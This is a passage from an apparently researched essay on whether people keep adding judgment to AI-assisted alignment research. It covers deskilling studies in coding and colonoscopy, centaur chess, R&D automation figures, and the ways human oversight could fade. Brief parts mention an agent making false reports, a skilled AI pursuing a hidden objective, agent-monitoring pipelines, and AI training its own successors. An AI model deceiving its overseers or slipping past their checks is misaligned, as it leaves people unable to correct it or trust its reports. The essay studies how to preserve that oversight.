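These scores imply an average of about 51% with AI, and so about 66% without it. People who used AI to understand the code therefore did about as well as, or better than, those without it. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no difference to scores, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than spending time on it.

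However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. The 86% comes from only two people. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show what anyone would remember a month later. Participants also had no reason to care about Trio beyond the experiment.

Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience. This matters for alignment because methods change so often that even senior researchers regularly have to learn something from scratch.

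Other experiments have had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that studies repeatedly find AI help can improve performance on a task while later performance without AI stays flat or falls, depending heavily on how people interact with the tool. The paper adds that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies can easily see how much people produce with AI, but not what they are learning.

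### What happened to doctors' skills

The best-known evidence that experts lose existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

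Other explanations are harder to rule out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports critics' objection that the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI deskilling and addiction, emphasises that chance decided which colonoscopies used AI, but that doesn't make the earlier patients comparable with the later ones. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

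*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
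| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before AI. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than before, five more often and two about as often. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure, 0.69, is below that interval, so a drop that large looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted slightly different things.

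Both results may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would not help a mixed team, which never stops using it. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have lost no skill because they never relied on AI, which didn't improve their detection rate. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout, and some did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which could hide a loss.

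### Is the same thing happening to researchers?

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of it. They handed over tasks to Claude that were easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept high-level design and decisions that needed taste for themselves.

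Researchers still get direct practice at the tasks they keep, but some miss out on incidental learning. One interviewee said that someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code but learns how the whole system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the person using it can miss that learning. People need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would notice the flaw.

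Other staff were less worried. Some said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, or expected to recover the rest if they needed them. One said that exploring and testing ideas faster had taught them more. These are the opinions of volunteers who weren't anonymous and who work for the company that makes the tool. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI was saving them time, and the staff might misjudge its effect on their skills just as badly. The survey also dates from August 2025, when Claude could do much less on its own.

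A field could run out of people with good judgment even if no individual loses a skill, because beginners may get less teaching as well as less practice. Several interviewees said Claude now answers questions that junior staff used to bring to them, though one senior engineer thought the juniors learned faster this way. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026), a survey of working researchers, five respondents raised concerns about training. One expected to need less help from students, because teaching them would take much longer than doing the work with AI.

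That survey reports opinions, and there seem to be no direct measurements of scientists' skills. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, calls deskilling perhaps the most serious effect on research institutions, particularly for junior researchers. But the experiment it relies on, by Shen and Tamkin, tested programmers.

Studies of programmers and doctors are an imperfect guide to alignment researchers. The trial tested knowledge of one library, and the colonoscopy studies tested a visual skill that doctors use in much the same way hundreds of times. Research judgment is broader and takes years to develop. The debugging result is probably the most relevant, because finding out why a program fails is similar to finding out why an experiment gave a strange result. The studies make it likely that researchers will know less about whatever they hand over. They don't show whether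 researchers learn which results to trust by writing code and reading transcripts, or whether those tasks are just work needed to get the results.

### Understanding less than one thinks

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. A scientist may mistake an AI system's explanation for her own understanding. She may also believe she has considered every plausible hypothesis when she has considered only those that AI tools can test.

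Suppose the agent in the honesty project gives a fluent explanation of why false reports fell from 29% to 3%. The researcher can repeat and defend it in a meeting, but if she can't predict what will happen when the team changes how it disguises the impossible tasks, she doesn't understand the result.

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, especially when a mathematical model fits their data well, because accurate predictions can look like knowledge of causes. The question here is whether AI makes this existing problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a reply to their essay, argues that scientists can avoid some of these illusions through expertise and by thinking carefully for themselves. If so, researchers who lose skills by relying on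 AI would also find the illusions harder to notice.

The evidence is mixed on whether people notice what they lose by relying on AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group reported learning less than the other group, and some of its members acknowledged gaps in their understanding. But they answered after taking a quiz that may have revealed those gaps, and researchers rarely have their understanding tested this way. *Brainrot* reports that people who gained new skills with AI were worse at answering technical questions and at identifying AI's limitations, yet more confident in what AI could do.

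### Can more experiments make up for learning less from each?

AI also lets researchers see many more experiments, which could improve their judgment. Oliver Sourbut proposes treating research taste as a stock, like capital. It grows as people observe experiments. It shrinks as they forget, and as the field moves on to questions where old lessons no longer apply. A simple version of this idea is:

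judgment next year = (1 − d) × judgment this year + E × L

- E is the number of experiments a researcher sees in a year.
- L is how much she learns from each.
- d is the share of her judgment that goes out of date or fades each year.

In the long run, a researcher's judgment settles at E × L / d. Suppose this level is 1 without AI, and AI triples the number of experiments she runs. If she learns half as much from each, her judgment settles at 1.5 (3 × 0.5). If she learns a fifth as much, it falls to 0.6 (3 × 0.2). It stays at 1 if she learns a third as much.

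The table assumes that a fifth of judgment fades each year. The expert starts at 1 and the beginner at 0.

| Situation | Expert after 1 year | Expert after 5 years | Long run | Beginner after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Three times the experiments, half the learning from each | 1.10 | 1.34 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| Three times the experiments, a fifth of the learning from each | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
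| AI does everything and the researcher learns nothing | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

An expert who learns a fifth as much from each experiment loses only 8% of her judgment in the first year, a loss that a laboratory would struggle to notice. The last row matches Bainbridge's fear, because after five years the expert still has a third of her judgment but the beginner has none.

Software engineer Sean Goedecke uses the same reasoning in *How does AI impact skill formation?* to criticise the conclusions people drew from Shen and Tamkin's trial. If programmers learn 75% as much from each task but do many more tasks, they may learn more overall. Goedecke isn't sure this happens, and suspects that nothing really replaces working through code by hand.

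The trial's scores roughly fit his figure, since 51% is about three-quarters of 66%. The lowest-scoring group, at 24%, scored more than a third as high as people without AI, so by this crude measure, doing three times as many tasks would leave even that group slightly ahead. But nobody in the trial did three times as many tasks, and the low scorers probably learned less than their scores suggest, because quiz scores include points for prior knowledge and lucky guesses.

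AI could also make judgment go out of date faster by speeding up research. If two-fifths of a researcher's judgment goes out of date each year instead of one-fifth, its long-run level drops from 1.5 to 0.75, which is lower than it would be without AI.

The effect of faster experiments on a researcher's judgment depends mostly on the kind of experiment. A researcher who tries ten ways of disguising a test in a week soon finds out which ones the model recognizes as tests, so faster feedback should improve her judgment of disguises. When she studies whether a model would cause harm after release, she may never learn whether she interpreted the results correctly, so running three times as many experiments could make her more confident without improving her judgment.

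### What might preserve judgment

Most tests of remedies concern education. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class, so AI built to teach doesn't have to reduce learning. It also cites a study in which feedback that made people reflect on their own thinking led them to hand less of it to AI. That is encouraging, but people who hand over less thinking may still lose skills. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) cites an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which found that AI without guardrails can harm learning.

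The usual suggestion for people already at work is regular practice without AI. Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Some Anthropic engineers occasionally solve problems without Claude to stay sharp, and Goedecke thinks software engineers may have to spend 20% of their time studying their code. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that students run experiments themselves and reproduce known results, even where a model has already predicted the outcome. These ideas are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that any of them preserves research judgment.

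Practice without AI is also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, even though those in the second pilot had been strictly warned not to. Developers who refuse to join trials because they would have to work without AI are unlikely to welcome a weekly day without it.

Bainbridge recommended simulators for operators who can't practise on the real plant. An alignment laboratory could build something similar from finished projects by planting mistakes in the agents' work and asking researchers to find them. Bainbridge also warned that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, so the training has to teach general strategies. Alignment researchers might practise listing rival explanations and choosing the experiment that would distinguish between them.

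A quicker option is for researchers to write down what they expect before they see a result, and their own explanation before they read the agent's. This takes a few minutes and makes them think about the experiment, as the more successful programmers did about their code. It also gives the laboratory a record of their predictions. If a researcher's predictions about the honesty project become less accurate as she delegates more of it, that is an early sign that her judgment is fading, at least on questions that an experiment can answer.

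## How long do people keep adding something as AI improves?

A researcher may keep all her judgment and still stop adding anything as the AI she works with improves. A human–AI team helps alignment bootstrapping only while its people make the research better. In chess, people may have improved on the best programs for about ten years after a computer first beat the world champion in a match, but they no longer seem to. People still matter in AI research, though the figures companies publish don't reliably show how long that will last.

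### What happened to chess teams

Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov at what he called advanced chess, in which each player could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, because the programs caught tactical mistakes for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

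In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs won with three computers and a good method for using them. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. According to *The Rise and Fall*, an account of these teams, the people steered the opening towards positions that suited their chess programs, and chose which program to follow when several disagreed.

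Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked through game records for evidence that teams were generally better than engines, which one surprising winner doesn't show. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) compares 850 performances from eight freestyle events between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. He had a later engine, Stockfish 4, analyse the moves, then measured how often players chose Stockfish's move and their average error.

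Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish most often, but slightly fewer than half of the best performances by average error. The match rate may overstate how well the teams played, because people tend to steer games towards positions with few reasonable moves, where it is easier to match an engine. Average error may understate it, because the engines with the lowest error had more time per game. People may therefore still have been adding something in 2008, but the records aren't enough to tell.

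The later evidence is thinner. The economist Tyler Cowen writes in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that engines became so strong years ago that it stopped making sense for people to team up with them. Engines built on different principles still disagree, but a program now chooses between them. In correspondence chess, where players can spend days on a move and consult engines, most games between strong players end in draws, so a small human contribution could fail to show up in the results. Nobody seems to have published results from a large match on equal hardware between engines alone and engines with a human partner.

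A person choosing between engines also adds less as the engines improve. If two engines with independent errors each find the best move in 80% of hard positions, a person who always chose correctly between them would raise the score to 96%. If each engine finds it 99% of the time, the same person would add only about one percentage point.

### Why research may go differently

Chess has a fixed goal and every game ends in a clear result, so engines could learn from millions of games against themselves and pick up even the kind of judgment that strong players had supplied. AI models have made similar gains on research tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it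 about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Choosing a research question doesn't produce a clear result the way a chess game does. A poor choice can look reasonable for years, so AI has less feedback to learn from, and people may keep their advantage for longer. But it will also be harder to notice when people have lost that advantage. Human–AI chess teams could find out by playing against engines that had no human partner.

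People also have a role in research that doesn't depend on being better than AI. The rules of chess define winning, but in alignment research someone has to decide what a safe model should do and how much risk is acceptable. People could keep the authority to make these decisions even after AI became better at judging the evidence. In that case, their involvement wouldn't show that they were improving the research.

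### How much do people still do?

Anthropic rates its own AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Claude "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

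The rise is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The index also measures how much people delegate, not how much they could still add. A task can move from level 3 to level 4 because Claude has improved or because people have stopped directing it closely.

People already see only a small part of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One of its monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. It screens for threats and misbehaviour, so it might miss bad science.

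OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows more directly where people step in. People intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of these tasks might have succeeded without help. The figure also excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include much of the fuzzy work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the company's priorities, but it is weak evidence, because an important decision can take very few words.

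On some tasks, people at OpenAI are already less needed. Several teams held regular sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises it. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. People remain in control and use AI mainly as a research assistant, but METR sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

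Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. This is far more than 1.9, partly because self-reports tend to be too high and partly because the two figures measure different things. METR found no significant bottleneck to further progress in capabilities. If a shortage of human judgment is slowing capabilities research, it isn't slowing it enough to prevent a rapid acceleration.

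Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who argues that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with little evidence about which human contributions still matter.

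### How long do people expect it to last?

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, argues in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing) that AI might become superhuman at many things without ever being able to do everything people do. Language models, for example, don't learn permanently from new tasks. He is answering Tomas Pueyo, who thinks AI will eventually be better than people even at its weakest skills, because AI improves quickly while human ability hardly changes.

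Mollick's best example is a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 reviews of medical research in two days, work that would normally take about 12 work-years. It couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so people still had to handle those cases. But an agent with an email account and better access to files could do both, so this example doesn't show a lasting human advantage. Mollick expects AI companies to concentrate on whichever weakness holds back everything else, which would suddenly remove some human tasks. He adds that every such jump in AI's abilities so far has left new tasks for people. But people may not be good at those new tasks.

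Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, makes a more specific forecast. Writing in March, he divides alignment research into four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Run a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Design a new test for sycophancy | Slower, but with no obvious barrier |
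| Formalising a concern | Define deception precisely enough to test for it | AI makes people about twice as productive; no large change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Decide which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

Eighteen months from March 2026 is September 2027. Africa argues that AI takes over tasks fastest when they are well specified and easy to check, give quick feedback, have plenty of training data and draw on few fields. Formalising a concern lacks several of these features. AI can suggest 20 definitions of deception, but someone has to recognise which one captures the worry.

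He calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin", and he lists developments that could prove him wrong. Better tools for checking claims about alignment would turn some fuzzy work into crisp work. Taste might also be a kind of search that AI can do once its general reasoning is good enough. In Anthropic's tests, its newer models were better at choosing the next step in research sessions, which gives that possibility some support.

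Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, which it thinks is unlikely, progress stalls, perhaps because good judgment doesn't come from more data and computing power. In the second, AI does most of the development while people choose directions and judge results. Anthropic believes the industry is probably heading there. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and people mostly oversee and verify the work. Anthropic describes research taste as a human advantage only "for now".

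Several people and companies have put dates on that last future, or on steps towards it:

- Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's target for March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.
- In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.
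- Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responds to METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, although the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

These dates are compatible with Africa's forecast, because he predicts what people will add to alignment research, while the others mainly predict when AI can build more capable AI. A system could train a more capable successor by improving benchmark scores and still be poor at judging whether that successor is safe. AI could then advance capabilities without people, but alignment would still depend on them.

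### Two ways the period can end

People can stop adding something because AI acquires the skill they were supplying. This apparently happened in chess, where a program now chooses between engines. People can also stop adding something while AI still lacks their skill, because they can no longer follow the work. There may be too much output to check in the time they have, the arguments may have become too hard, or their own skills may have faded.

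The plan fails if people lose track of the work before AI acquires the judgment it lacks. Agents would still propose research and people would still approve it, but nobody would supply the judgment the plan depends on. If AI acquires that judgment first, that alone doesn't break the plan, because the research can continue without people improving its quality. People would still need a reason to trust the AI, since a skilled system could pursue a hidden objective, but that danger doesn't come from the loss of the human role.

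The two endings can look the same in the figures that companies publish now. Suppose a laboratory plants 100 flaws a year in its agents' research, and records how many AI reviewers find alone and how many they find together with people. The numbers here are invented:

| Situation | Flaws AI finds alone | Flaws the team finds | Tasks in which people intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 80 | 50% |
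| Later, if AI acquires the skill | 95 | 95 | 10% |
| Later, if people lose track | 60 | 62 | 10% |

In both cases, interventions fall from 50% to 10% and Claude's score on Anthropic's index would probably rise. But the team misses 5 flaws in one case and 38 in the other. To tell which case it is in, the laboratory has to test the AI alone as well as the team.

Anthropic's data on coding sessions have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, and that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session, and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. The gain is so large that most of it is probably real improvement. But if people stopped noticing some mistakes, they would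 make fewer corrections, which could also raise the success rate.

Planted flaws cover only the kinds people can think of, so a laboratory could also compare how well people and the AI predict the results of new experiments. If the AI catches up while people remain accurate, it is acquiring the skill. If people's predictions get worse and the AI's don't improve, people are losing track of the research. A growing number of approved results that later fail to replicate would also suggest that people are losing track. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only an anecdote, but a laboratory could easily ask its staff how often it happens.

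People's contribution can also end at different times for different tasks. In the honesty project, AI may already write the code well enough that a person adds little. That lets the team run many more experiments, and each one adds to what people must understand before they judge whether the new model is safe. If AI's output keeps growing faster than its judgment improves, people are likely to lose track of the evidence before AI can judge it for them. The team can delay this by running fewer experiments if the problem is the amount of work, but that helps much less if people can't follow the arguments at all.
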